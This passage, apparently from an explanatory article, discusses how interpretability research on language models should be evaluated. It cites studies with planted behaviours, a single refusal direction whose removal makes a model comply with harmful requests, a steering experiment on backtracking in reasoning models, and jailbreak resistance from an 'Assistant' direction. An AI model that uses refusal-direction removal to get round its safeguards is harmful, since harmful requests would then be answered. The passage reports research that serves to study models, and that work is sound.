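Some researchers worry that if the field judges everything by tasks of this kind, it will lose its understanding of models without gaining reliable measurements. A team that needs a better score has little reason to find out why a method works. The scores can also be misleading. Tools that helped with planted behaviours did not improve Karvonen and colleagues' predictions about natural ones, so a team that relied on a single kind of test could spend years improving the wrong tool.

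Google DeepMind's team replies that a task can test understanding, as long as the explanation makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

The team gives a more elaborate example from research on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared such a model with the base model it came from and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. When the researchers wrote "Wait" for the base model, it continued fairly well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text, used the reasoning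 model only to determine when it should backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The score on this task also measured how well the researchers had understood what the training taught.

The reply is less complete on whether the measurements are reliable, because researchers still have to notice when a task gives misleading results. But the older programme's measures were no more reliable, as the team had found with its SAE scores in 2024. When two tasks give conflicting results about a tool, researchers at least learn that something is wrong with one of the tasks.

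Researchers also can't always name a task at the start. Google DeepMind's team tries to allow for this by letting them follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a task that could confirm what they found. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the period no more than once.

One of the team's own examples suggests that this may be too strict. In a project that Lindsey supervised, Christina Lu and her colleagues began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. They worked for a month or two without a definite goal before finding a direction in the activations that corresponded to this character. Only then could they set practical tasks, such as testing whether strengthening that direction made a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have failed if it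 had started with tasks, but adds that Lindsey's team is more likely than most to come across something interesting because it has early access to new models and unpublished training data.

Full reverse-engineering fits badly into a two-week trial or an 18-month plan because its main advantage over other methods, the ability to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, would come only when the work is nearly complete. But its supporters could still test partial results. For example, they could use circuits to answer Karvonen and colleagues' questions about edited prompts and see whether they do better than someone who has only read the transcript.
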